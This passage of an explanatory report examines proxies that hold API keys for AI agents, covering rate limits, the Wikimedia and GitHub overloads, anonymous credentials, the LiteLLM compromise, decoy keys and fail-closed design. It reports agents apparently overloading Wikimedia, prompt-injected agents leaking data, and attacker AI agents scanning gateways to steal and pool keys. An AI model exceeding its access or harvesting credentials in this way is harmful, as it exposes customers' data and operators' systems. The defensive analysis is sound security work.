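An agent that handles one ticket a minute reads at most 60 customers' data in an hour, so a limit of 80 customers an hour leaves room. The proxy should count customers in the provider's responses, not in the requested paths, so that the counter still works if a path rule fails. A page of the customer list contains 100 customers, which is over the limit, so the proxy would withhold even the first page. An agent that fetched customers one by one would need 26 days to copy all 50,000, and the alert would reach staff within the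 first hour.

The proxy can count the records returned by a read after the provider responds, because the agent hasn't seen them yet, but it has to count writes such as refunds and deletions before forwarding the request.

A token bucket is also the wrong tool for the refund limit. A bucket that holds $500 and refills by $500 a day allows up to $1,000 in 24 hours, since *B* + *r* · *t* is 500 + 500. A limit that resets at midnight has the same problem, because agents could refund $500 just before midnight and $500 just after. A sliding 24-hour window caps the total at $500. One mistaken deletion can do serious harm, so the shop shouldn't refill the deletion limit automatically. Staff can authorise each deletion instead.

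These counters must also outlast the agent's session. If the proxy stored them with the agent's token, a new token would reset them. Restarting the proxy would also reset them if it kept them only in memory.

### Slack's limits on reading messages

In 2025, Slack used a rate limit mainly to restrict what apps could read. According to Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), the change took effect on May 29 and covers the two methods that fetch messages from channels and threads. It applies to new commercial apps that Slack hasn't approved for its Marketplace, and to new installations of existing ones. Apps that customers build for themselves are exempt. Slack's documentation still showed these limits in late November 2026.

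| | New commercial apps outside the Marketplace | Apps customers build for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a minute | 1 | 50 or more |
| Messages per request | 15 | 1,000 |
| Time to read a million messages with one method | 46 days | 20 minutes or less |

The limit is effective against bulk copying because it caps both the number of requests and the amount of data in each. If Slack had reduced only the number of requests, an app could still have read 1,000 messages a minute, or a million in under 17 hours.

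Slack says it changed its rate limits to prevent unvetted apps from taking large amounts of data, and it links the change to the growing power of AI systems. APIs You Won't Hate's *About Slack's new rate limits* suggests that Slack wants to keep its data away from language models, including customers' own. Apps that customers build for themselves are exempt from the limits, contrary to what the article says. But the change gives Slack more control over which AI companies can use its customers' messages, since commercial apps now need its approval to read them at a useful speed. In July 2025, the AI company Dust suspended Slack data collection for new customers while it worked to get an app into Slack's Marketplace.

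Slack's limit only partly protects against misled agents. Fifteen messages are enough to reveal a password, so the limit doesn't replace rules about which channels an agent may read. Slack also sets the limit by type of app, so a company's own agent can still read 50,000 messages a minute after a prompt injection unless the company adds a stricter limit in its own proxy.

Rate limits that vary by app type can also be applied to the wrong apps. On September 26, 2025, a faulty condition about app types caused Slack to rate-limit custom-built apps by accident, including on the two methods for reading messages. Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025) reports that the disruption lasted about three and a quarter hours. An agent that obeyed each instruction to wait and retry could have kept doing so the whole time, so the proxy should alert staff when refusals continue for more than a few minutes.

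## What do recent overloads show about the limits API owners need?

A proxy protects a provider only if the operator runs one and sets its limits well. Providers also get requests from agents without a proxy and from scrapers, which are programs that copy data in bulk, so providers need their own limits. Overloads at Wikimedia and GitHub in 2026 showed several ways such limits can fail.

### Four days of overload at Wikimedia

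The Wikidata Query Service lets anyone search Wikidata, a free database of facts run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that also runs Wikipedia. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) summarises Wikimedia's incident report on an overload of the service from May 7 to 11, 2026. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old.

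On October 5, Wikimedia announced that it had found heavy traffic from agents it believes OpenAI ran. The agents made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages and sent hundreds of thousands of data queries, Greig reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026). Wikimedia said only that this traffic "may have contributed" to the May outage, according to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). A Reuters story in Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), makes a stronger claim, describing the traffic as the apparent trigger. OpenAI told Reuters that it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity.

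According to Novaknown, Wikimedia's incident report blames "aggressive web scrapers" and doesn't name OpenAI. Wikimedia has good reason to be cautious, because its query service depends on Blazegraph, a database program that its developers abandoned in 2018. The service had similar trouble in November 2025, when engineers at first found no obviously abusive traffic, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *WDQS high load/lag incident 2025-11-10* (2025).

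Wikimedia Phabricator's *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), the engineers' notes on the May outage, shows how one of Wikimedia's own limits made things worse. When scrapers overloaded the database, it began rejecting requests to reduce its load, including those from Wikimedia's updater, the program that copies new edits from Wikidata into the query service. The updater received 429 errors, so the query service's data became stale. Once the service had fallen far enough behind, a separate safeguard slowed requests to wikidata.org itself.

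That safeguard slows only bots that respect Wikimedia's lag signal, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Pywikibot reports maxlag retry error*. Those bots therefore had to wait, while the scrapers could continue. A provider can keep its own maintenance programs running by reserving capacity for them, and Wikimedia's engineers prepared a change that exempts the updater from the limit.

Wikimedia also had trouble finding out who was causing the load. On Friday, May 8, it set new rate limits based on a sample of one in 128 requests to all Wikimedia projects, but the outage continued through the weekend. On Monday, staff searched the query service's own logs and found a scraper that the sample had missed. After they applied a rule to it, timeouts returned to normal. According to Novaknown, the earlier limits had also restricted legitimate users, and Wikimedia later lifted those limits.

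A sample of requests can easily miss a caller that sends a few demanding requests. A scraper that sent one slow query a second would appear in such a sample about 675 times a day, among requests to every Wikimedia site. Even 900,000 queries spread over the outage would average fewer than three a second. Measuring the server time each caller uses, as GitHub does, would make such a scraper much easier to find.

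### One limit for all of GitHub's users

On April 9, 2026, an overload unrelated to scrapers delayed about 84% of requests to start a session with GitHub's coding agent, according to the company's availability report for April (GitHub, 2026). Waits peaked at 54 minutes, compared with the usual 15 to 40 seconds, and about 22,700 workflows started late or failed to start.

A client update tripled or quadrupled requests to an internal endpoint, so GitHub's service reached a rate limit sooner than usual. The limit should have applied only to the installation (one customer's copy of an app) that triggered it, but a bug applied it to every user. A second bug kept the limit in force after it should have reset, which caused further outages that day. GitHub turned off the faulty cache and gave the service a separate credential for each installation, so one installation could no longer use up the limit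 for the rest.

A provider can set separate limits only for callers it can tell apart. Because the shop's agents and staff share one key, the provider can't refuse agent 7 alone. Giving each of the 20 agents its own key would solve this, but if each key had its own limit of 600 requests a minute, the shop could send 12,000 a minute. The provider therefore needs one limit for each key and another for the whole account.

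Clients also have to recognise a refusal. On May 5, GitHub was adding virtual machines for its automation service when it reached one of its own rate limits. Its software should have slowed down, but the response had a code that didn't trigger the waiting logic, according to GitHub's May report (2026). About 13.5% of the jobs that requested a standard machine failed.

### A scraper with 600,000 addresses

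On April 27, a scraper evaded the limits on GitHub's public API by spreading its requests over more than 600,000 internet addresses and using no account. GitHub says the evasion was deliberate. All the requests carried matching information about the sender, which suggests a common source. For nearly two hours, up to 65% of some kinds of search timed out or returned an error. GitHub didn't attribute the traffic to AI agents.

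The scraping made up 30% of the day's searches, all within about four hours. If the other 70% was spread evenly over the day, GitHub received about 3.6 times its normal search traffic during those hours. A stricter limit on each address wouldn't have helped much, because 600,000 addresses making just ten searches an hour each can still send 6 million an hour, or about 1,700 a second.

Limits by address also work poorly when many people use agents on the same platform. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that agents on a large AI platform send their requests from a small range of addresses and run the same software. Blocking one address after an attack could therefore block many honest users. An address is a poor basis for a quota because it can represent thousands of users or a tiny fraction of one scraper.

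GitHub limited the damage better on June 8, when another surge of automated anonymous traffic arrived, because it handled signed-out requests on a separate group of servers. According to GitHub's June report (2026), about 17% of signed-out requests to the affected pages timed out, but signed-in users saw no effect. Some automated jobs failed because they downloaded files without signing in. The separation worked even though GitHub didn't know who was sending the traffic, and I would copy it first.

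### GitHub's plans for growth

Legitimate agents are also increasing the load. In October 2025, GitHub began carrying out a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had decided to design for 30 times its current scale. In a late April post, GitHub (2026) attributed this decision mainly to a sharp rise in software development by agents since the second half of December. Agents and the people using them were creating more repositories, proposing more changes and making more API calls.

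GitHub is moving much of its service to Microsoft's Azure cloud, and it reported in May that it had more than doubled its effective capacity in four months. By June, it was also making about 97% of its API rate-limiting decisions at a gateway in front of the main application, so those decisions no longer compete for resources with the requests they are supposed to control. GitHub was also using 5% of its real traffic to test a system that drops low-priority database queries under strain, before users notice a failure.

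The expansion has been uneven. In June, GitHub served 43% of its Git traffic from Azure, short of its 50% target. It had also paused the move of its main application for about a month after a stability incident. GitHub reported ten incidents in April, nine in May, six in June and five in August, according to its August report (GitHub, 2026), and eight in October, according to *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026). Faulty changes or tools, rather than excess traffic, caused most of April's incidents, so these counts are weak evidence of whether the extra capacity is keeping up with agents.

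### Asking agents to identify themselves

In its October statement, Wikimedia asked AI companies to make their agents easy for nonprofit website owners to identify, so that the owners can choose how to deal with them. Its engineers had already had to block traffic without reliable labels. After scrapers took the query service down in January, an engineer hastily imposed a block that also rejected a user whose program made two requests an hour, according to Novaknown.

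Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, propose standard headers for this purpose. A research assistant working for a subscriber might send something like this:

```
Agent-Identity: example-assistant/2
Agent-Represents: user/subscribed
Agent-Intent: research
Agent-Rate-Class: standard
```

Another header would carry a token linking the agent to its user's account. Providers that don't support the headers could ignore them, so adoption could be gradual. To prevent impersonation, the agent's operator would sign the identity, and the provider would check the signature against a public register. A similar system already helps mail servers verify where an email came from.

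A signature can prove who runs an agent, but not what the agent is used for. A company could collect training data under the label "research". Providers should therefore base large quotas on facts they can check, such as a signed identity or a paid account, and give callers without a label a small quota in a separate pool. Otherwise an agent could get more access by not identifying itself.

Once a provider can recognise heavy users, it can also offer them a separate service. Wikimedia Enterprise gives companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft faster access to more data than scraping would, according to *Wikimedia Foundation strikes deals with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, and Perplexity*. This suits planned downloads by large companies, but it doesn't stop an agent from querying the free service without its operator noticing.

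### Counting requests without naming the caller

If the provider identifies only the platform, one user could exhaust the whole platform's quota, the same problem GitHub had on April 9. The provider could ask for each user's name, but then it could track what everyone does through their agents. In October 2025, Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and overload, proposed using anonymous credentials to limit each user without learning who they are.

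Its starting point is an existing system called Privacy Pass, in which a user gets a fixed number of single-use tokens, such as 100 an hour. It relies on a blind signature, which works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature reaches the paper inside, but the signer never sees what is written there. For an agent, the process would go as follows:

1. The user logs in to the AI platform, which confirms to the issuer that this user may have more tokens.
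2. The user's software picks a random 32-byte string, disguises it mathematically and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer signs the disguised string. The software removes the disguise and is left with the original string and a valid signature, which together form a token.
4. The agent attaches the token to a request. The API checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the string before.

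The issuer never saw the original string, so it can't tell which user spent the token, even if it works with the API's owner. But Cloudflare finds three weaknesses in this system. Issuing each token takes about half a kilobyte of traffic, so 1,000 requests take 500 kilobytes. A user can't safely spend the same token at two websites, because the sites could compare records and link the visits, so the system can't give each user a quota at every site. And a provider that detects an attack can't cancel the attacker's remaining tokens.

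Cloudflare's answer combines two newer designs. An Anonymous Rate-limited Credential (ARC) lets an agent derive a fixed number of unlinkable requests for each website from a single credential. An Anonymous Credit Token (ACT) holds a balance that the API can reduce. Suppose a public search API gives each user 100 credits:

1. The agent receives an ARC credential that it can use once at each website.
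2. It presents this credential to the search API and receives an ACT credential worth 100 credits.
3. It sends a simple search. The API charges 1 credit and returns a new credential worth 99.
4. It sends a search that takes much longer. The API charges 40 credits and returns a credential worth 59.
5. It sends a request that is clearly part of an attack. The API returns no new credential, so the agent can't continue.

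The agent sends the API a zero-knowledge proof that the balance is in the permitted range. This kind of proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The balance stays hidden because an unusual number, such as 59, could be used to recognise the same user later. To prove that a balance of 12 isn't negative, the agent proves that it can write the balance in binary digits (1100) and that those digits add up to the hidden total.

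The agent must wait for each new ACT credential before making its next request to that API. This slows down honest agents that would otherwise send several requests at once, but it prevents one user from filling the server with slow queries. ARC alone allows parallel requests, but a provider can't revoke it.

Cloudflare measured how long a server takes to issue and check each kind of credential. Multiplying its figures gives these totals for 1,000 requests:

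| Method | Issuing | Checking | Total server time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Privacy Pass tokens | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 2,727 ms |
| A faster kind of single-use token | 99 ms | 57 ms | 156 ms |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 741 ms |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 1,785 ms |

The new credentials take much less computation to issue but more to check. Even so, ACT takes the server less than 2 milliseconds per request, which is trivial for a database search that takes seconds. An API that answers millions of very simple requests might reasonably use the faster single-use tokens.

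ARC and ACT face bigger obstacles than speed. In these versions, the issuer and the API must share a private key, so only websites behind Cloudflare could accept a credential that Cloudflare issued. Both designs were at an early stage of standardisation in October 2025, and Cloudflare had only a small demonstration, in which an MCP server issued credentials that each allowed three requests. The system also depends on the AI platform to limit how many credentials each user gets. Cloudflare expects platforms to do this because an issuer could stop trusting one that let users have too many.

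That arrangement suits a platform whose users misbehave. It would help less if the platform's own agents caused the problem, as Wikimedia believes they did, because OpenAI would then have been vouching for itself. A signed platform identity and a company-wide quota would have been simpler and more useful. Credentials would work better against a scraper like the one at GitHub, which wouldn't automatically get a credential for each of its 600,000 addresses. But the provider would have to restrict all requests without credentials, including those from people whose browsers don't support credentials.

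### Should an agent have the same access as its user?

Bandara and colleagues argue that an agent acting for a person should inherit that person's access, "no more, no less". An agent should be able to read any page that is open to everyone, and a subscriber's agent shouldn't need a second subscription. They consider it unjustifiable to block all agents when many represent people the website would welcome. By the same principle, a person who may not copy a million pages for resale may not use an agent to do it. They would make exceptions only for training commercial models and for collecting content on behalf of many users.

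This is a fair rule for who may see what, but it works less well for the amount of traffic. In Cloudflare's example, a person makes one request every ten seconds, while an agent might make five in one second, which is 50 times the rate. Websites have never needed to write down a limit for human readers because people are slow. An agent with the same formal rights can therefore put a much larger load on a site. Wikimedia reported in 2025 that bots had driven a 50% increase in its bandwidth use since 2024.

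Some of the evidence for restricting agents is about crawlers, which collect pages in bulk. Bandara and colleagues cite Cloudflare figures from mid-2025, when Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI's and 14 for Google's. These figures don't show that an assistant looking up one page for its user is a burden. Bandara and colleagues want websites to rate-limit agents instead of blocking them, so they disagree with the owners less than their principle suggests.

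API owners still have to decide whether agents should have a separate quota. If every agent inherits its user's full quota, someone who starts 20 agents gets 20 quotas. If the agents share the user's quota, one stuck in a loop can use it up and lock the user out. GitHub's apps can lock out their users' own tokens this way. I think the user's quota should cover both the user and their agents, with a smaller limit within it for agents.

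The same goes for data. An agent should never have more permissions than its user, and it shouldn't get all of the user's permissions automatically. The agent that leaked private GitHub projects in 2025 was able to do so because it had the same access as its user.

The shop's provider could apply this to quotas by issuing separate keys for agents and staff, and setting the agents' combined limit below the shop's total limit. That would keep some capacity for the staff even if the shop had no proxy.

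## What happens when the proxy itself fails or is broken into?

Moving the shop's key from the agents' machines to the proxy makes the proxy a valuable target. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of getting into any given machine in a year. If 20 machines each hold a copy of the key, the chance that it is stolen that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If only the proxy holds it, the chance is 1%.

The trade is less favourable for a company whose 20 agents each use a different service. The company can expect to lose 0.2 keys a year whether it keeps one key on each machine or all 20 in a proxy, but a single break-in at the proxy takes all of them. A proxy's risk will also differ from an agent's. The proxy is safer because it doesn't run code that a model wrote or follow instructions in tickets, but attackers have more reason to target it.

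### The altered LiteLLM packages

NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports 95 million downloads in one month for LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that holds companies' keys to AI models.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) give the company's understanding of how LiteLLM was attacked. LiteLLM's build system used a security scanner called Trivy without specifying a version, and so ran a copy that attackers had altered. All steps of the build shared one environment, which also contained the long-lived keys for publishing new releases, so any step could read them.

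On March 24, 2026, attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. Version 1.82.7 had a credential stealer in the gateway's own code. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the stealer could work on machines that never ran the gateway. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the stealer looked for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to `models.litellm.cloud`, an address that doesn't belong to LiteLLM.

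LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Integrity360 says they were discovered at 11:48, after a bug in the stealer crashed some researchers' system, which is hard to reconcile with the packages being gone by about 11:20. LiteLLM warns anyone who installed the package before 16:00 without specifying a version, and operators should go by that longer period.

The size of the theft is also uncertain. Hartman's draft says the campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials and affected about 500,000 corporate identities. LiteLLM's notice, which the draft cites for the attack, gives neither figure, and Hartman's figures may include victims of the campaign's other attacks. Infostealers, a site that analysed the stolen data, counted 433,909 files. It traced 118,829 of the dumps from automated build machines to 2,488 company domains, an average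 of 48 per domain. The file count is not a count of identities, and a build that runs many times can leave many dumps with the same keys, so the number of companies is a better measure of the damage.

The attack is weaker evidence than it seems for Hartman's point that concentrating keys in one process is dangerous. The gateway's official container image was unaffected because it pins its package versions. Much of the data that Infostealers traced came from build machines with keys in their environments, the scattered arrangement that a proxy is supposed to replace.

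The shop can protect its own proxy in the same way, by specifying exact versions and waiting a few days before installing a new release. LiteLLM now also signs its container images, so users can check where they came from. If credential-stealing malware gets in, the shop needs to replace more than the proxy's main key. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) advises users to replace every credential that LiteLLM's environment could reach.

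### AI agents that search for gateways

Attackers who can log in to a proxy over the internet don't need to alter its software. Amazon runs a network of decoy servers called MadPot. Amazon's security chief, Moses, says MadPot received requests from attackers' AI agents from October 3 to November 5, 2026. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program that tests security by trying to break in, and their requests included working notes on other attacks.

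Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) summarises Amazon's post. The decoys posed as AI model services, and the agents treated them as real. In one campaign, agents searched the internet for LiteLLM and similar gateways, extracted AI provider keys from them, tested the keys and pooled those that worked. The attackers then used stolen keys to pay for the models that searched for more keys.

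Many of the ways in were simple. The agents looked for unfinished installations, management pages without a login, and gateways that still used LiteLLM's default master key. Their notes covered "hundreds of targets", but that count includes targets they had only scouted, so it doesn't show how many gateways lost keys.

ARTEX is easy to get, even though its developer withdrew it in October. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says that copies still circulate and that researchers had found over 1,600 ARTEX control consoles exposed to the internet. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, reports that attack attempts on AI systems seen by MadPot rose by about 800% in six months. MadPot's systems are decoys, so this figure measures attackers' interest better than their success.

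Some attacks on real gateways have succeeded. Microsoft (2026) describes a LiteLLM installation where attackers collected secrets from the running program, copied data from its database and installed software to mine cryptocurrency.

A proxy can also have unsafe defaults. Tuskira's open-source gateway gives each type of agent a profile that lists the tools it may use. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI Agent Gateway* that if the operator doesn't tie an agent's key to a profile, whoever holds the key can name any profile in the request. In the shop, a ticket agent with such a key could ask for the finance team's tools.

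The shop can avoid most of these attacks by putting the proxy on a private network, changing every default password and letting only administrators reach the management page. But the agents still have to reach the proxy, so someone who takes over an agent's machine can attack the proxy from there.

### Separating decisions from keys

Hartman's draft divides the broker into two parts so that a break-in to one doesn't expose everything. When agent 7 asks to read customer 812's orders, the first part checks the request against the policy and signs its decision, but has no access to any key. The second part checks the signature, gets the key and provides the access, but never decides what to allow.

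Hartman says that an attacker who compromises one part doesn't gain control of the other. This is true of the keys, but an attacker who controls the first part can sign an approval for the whole customer list, and the second part will act on it. The shop could give the second part a short list of requests to refuse even if the first part has signed them, such as requests for customer lists and payment data. That would break Hartman's rule that the second part makes no policy decisions, but I think it's worth it.

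An attacker who controls the second part can get the keys. Hartman requires this part to fetch each key from the vault only when needed and erase it from memory straight afterwards. Attackers do target keys in memory. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers queried LiteLLM's running process for its master key. Fetching on demand helps most when a proxy serves hundreds of APIs, since few of the keys are in memory at once. The shop would gain little because it has only one key and uses it about once a second. An attacker who stays in the second part can also wait for each key to arrive, or request them all, so the vault should raise an alarm if the proxy suddenly fetches far more keys than usual.

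Keys also need protection on disk. The proxy in *Credentials & Connections* never shows a key again after storing it, even to administrators, but it stores keys unencrypted unless the operator turns on its vault. Without the vault, anyone who copied the disk could read them.

Hartman's draft uses a vault backed by a hardware security module, a device that encrypts and signs data without releasing its own key. A stolen disk or backup is useless without the device. But most APIs require the caller to send the credential itself, so the vault has to decrypt it for each use, and an attacker who controls the second part can also request decryption. The device fully protects only credentials used for signing, such as a GitHub App's private key, because these never have to leave it.

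A large company can also limit the damage from a break-in by running several proxies. If the support and finance teams each have their own, with separate keys and administrators, an attacker who gets into one doesn't get the other's keys.

### Logs that the proxy can't change

After a break-in, the shop needs to know which records the attacker read. An attacker who controls the proxy will want to remove that evidence, so Hartman puts the log in a separate system where neither part of the broker can change or delete entries. The entries are also chained. Each includes a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the hash before it:

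*h*ₙ = *H*(*entry*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An attacker who also controls the log system could recalculate all of them, so the shop should regularly save the latest hash somewhere else.

Chaining doesn't help if the proxy never logs a request. Hartman suggests comparing the proxy's log with the provider's. If the provider recorded 4,000 requests under the agents' key and the proxy recorded 3,500, someone made 500 requests that the proxy didn't log. The shop can make this comparison only if the agents and the staff use separate keys.

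The log can become a store of sensitive data. Tuskira's demonstration setup saves the full text of requests to AI models and their responses, up to 1 MiB each, unless the operator turns this off. The shop's log needs to record the agent, ticket, method, path and result, but not the customer's message.

### Decoy keys

Hartman recommends storing decoy keys among the real ones. A decoy key gives access to nothing of value, and nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so any use is a sign of theft.

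Decoys can expose attackers quickly. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a network of fake computers that offered decoy Amazon keys in configuration files. Over six days, six machines that hrbrmstr attributes to a single attacker stole 53 of the keys. The attacker tried each key on Amazon's AI model service within ten seconds of stealing it, which triggered alerts. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports that all 59 runs of ARTEX in an Amazon cloud environment containing decoys touched one, most within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and ran the test itself, so attackers in other environments may not find them as reliably.

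A decoy raises the alarm only after an attacker has broken in. Someone who copies the whole store gets the real key along with the decoy and could start using it within seconds. The proxy's operator should therefore set the alarm to revoke the real keys automatically, although the provider may take time to apply the revocation. A patient attacker might also copy only the keys that the proxy uses and never touch a decoy.

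If the shop's provider can't report the use of a decoy, the shop can put a decoy for another service, such as Amazon's, next to its real key.

### Refusing requests when a part is down

A system fails closed if it refuses requests when it can't check them, and fails open if it lets them through. When the whole proxy goes down, credential injection fails closed automatically, because the agents have no key of their own. The operator has to decide what happens when only one part fails, such as when the policy check stops responding but the part that adds the key still works.

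Hartman's draft has a rule for each part:

| Part that fails | Rule in the draft | Effect in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Policy decisions | Refuse everything | No new access for the agents |
| Key delivery | Refuse everything | No new access for the agents |
| Vault | Refuse everything | No new access for the agents |
| Log | Refuse everything | No new access, even if all the other parts work |
| Approval by people | Continue low-risk requests, refuse the rest | Replies go out, but refunds over $50 wait |
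| Agents' identity service | Start no new sessions, but let existing ones continue | Agents already at work can continue for up to an hour by default |

The rule for the log keeps an attacker from disabling the log first and then reading records without leaving a trace. But it also means that a full disk could stop all the support agents, and an attacker could cause this by filling the log with refused requests. The proxy can prevent this attack by recording repeated refusals as a single entry with a count.

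In the shop, the agents answer 20 tickets a minute, so a 30-minute outage leaves 600 customers waiting. That does less harm than an unchecked agent copying the customer list. Failing open makes sense only for requests that would be harmless without a check, such as reading public delivery times.

### Emergency access

During a long outage, someone will probably suggest pasting the real key into the agents' settings until the proxy is back. The key could then stay there for months, as keys did in the startup scripts at Maiti's healthcare company. Hartman lists this kind of pressure as a serious threat and considers the remaining risk a matter of governance.

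The draft's answer is an official emergency procedure that two people must authorise together. It skips the policy check but still logs everything, expires after 30 minutes by default, and requires a review afterwards. This is much better than a secret bypass because the access ends automatically and somebody has to explain it.

But the procedure still depends on the vault, the key delivery and the log, so it doesn't help if any of them is down. I would give this access only to people, because hostile tickets keep arriving while the policy check is off, and that would make it dangerous to give to the agents. The shop's staff can already reach the provider through their own screens, so they can handle urgent tickets without any emergency access for the agents.

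### How much downtime a proxy adds

An agent can work only when both the proxy and the API are running. If each is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both are up about 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999). Adding the proxy therefore doubles downtime in a 30-day month from about 43 minutes to about 86.

Splitting the proxy into parts makes this worse. Suppose the policy check, key delivery, vault and log each run on a separate machine with 99.9% availability, and every request needs all four as well as the API. The whole chain is then up 0.999⁵ = 99.5% of the time, so the agents are cut off for about 216 minutes a month. The separation limits the damage from a break-in, but it adds more than two hours of downtime a month compared with a proxy on a single machine.

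A second copy of the proxy can prevent much of this downtime. Both copies would be down at once for less than three seconds a month if they failed independently, but they run the same software and use the same policy, so one faulty update can stop both. The shop should update one copy, watch it for a while and then update the other. If the store that holds the shared rate limits fails, each copy can fall back to enforcing half of each limit.

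### The work of keeping it running

The delay from the extra network hop is usually the smaller problem. Uppala's proxy took about 1.5 milliseconds on a single machine, but a distant one might add 50 milliseconds per request. A support ticket with three requests would then take 0.15 seconds longer, which no customer would notice. An agent that made 10,000 requests one after another would take over eight minutes longer.

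Keeping the policy up to date takes more effort. If the provider moves `/customers/812/orders` to `/v2/customers/812/orders`, the proxy will reject every order lookup until someone adds the new path to the allowlist. This failure is easy to notice. If the provider instead renames the field `left_warehouse` to `dispatched_on`, the proxy's field filter will silently remove the new field, and the agents will tell customers they don't know when their parcels left. A scheduled test that looks up a sample order and checks the answer would catch both problems.

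The work of updating the policy grows with the number of APIs. The shop has only one API and three permitted requests, but a company whose agents use 50 APIs will need people whose job includes reading providers' announcements and changing the rules.

Waiting before each update to the proxy's software would have protected users from the altered LiteLLM packages, but it also leaves known flaws open for longer. On June 8, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a LiteLLM flaw to its list of flaws under active attack, according to Brandefense. A reasonable compromise is to wait a week or two before installing ordinary releases, but to install security fixes as soon as someone has confirmed that they are genuine.

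### Who should run a proxy?

Hartman intends the same design for everyone. A person at home would run three components on one computer: the identity service, the policy check, and a proxy combined with the vault. A team of 5 to 50 people would use the same three, and a company with thousands of agents would use five or more on dedicated machines. Someone who takes over the home computer gets both the policy check and the keys, so the home version's trust model is weaker than the company's, though the draft describes them as identical.

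For one person with one agent, the full design is rarely worth the work. A key with few permissions and an early expiry date removes most of the risk. If the agent runs its own code or reads text from strangers, a sandbox with a built-in proxy, such as Docker's, adds protection for little effort. A separate gateway on a public server could easily make things worse, because many attackers are searching for them.

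A proxy suits the shop because its 20 agents share one powerful key, anyone can send them text, and three rules cover nearly all their work. Two copies of a simple proxy on a private network, with a log on another machine, would be enough. Splitting policy decisions from key delivery would add downtime to protect a single key, so the shop can wait to do that until its agents use more services.

A company with thousands of agents can hardly do without a proxy, because nobody could keep track of that many scattered keys. It also has the most to lose from a break-in, so it needs the separate parts, the hardware-backed vault and engineers on call. Hartman's draft suggests that such a company could pay a security provider to run the broker. That saves work, but a provider that holds many customers' keys is an even more valuable target. The company would have to check that its keys are isolated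 from other customers' and that storing them with the provider doesn't break any rules about which country they must stay in.
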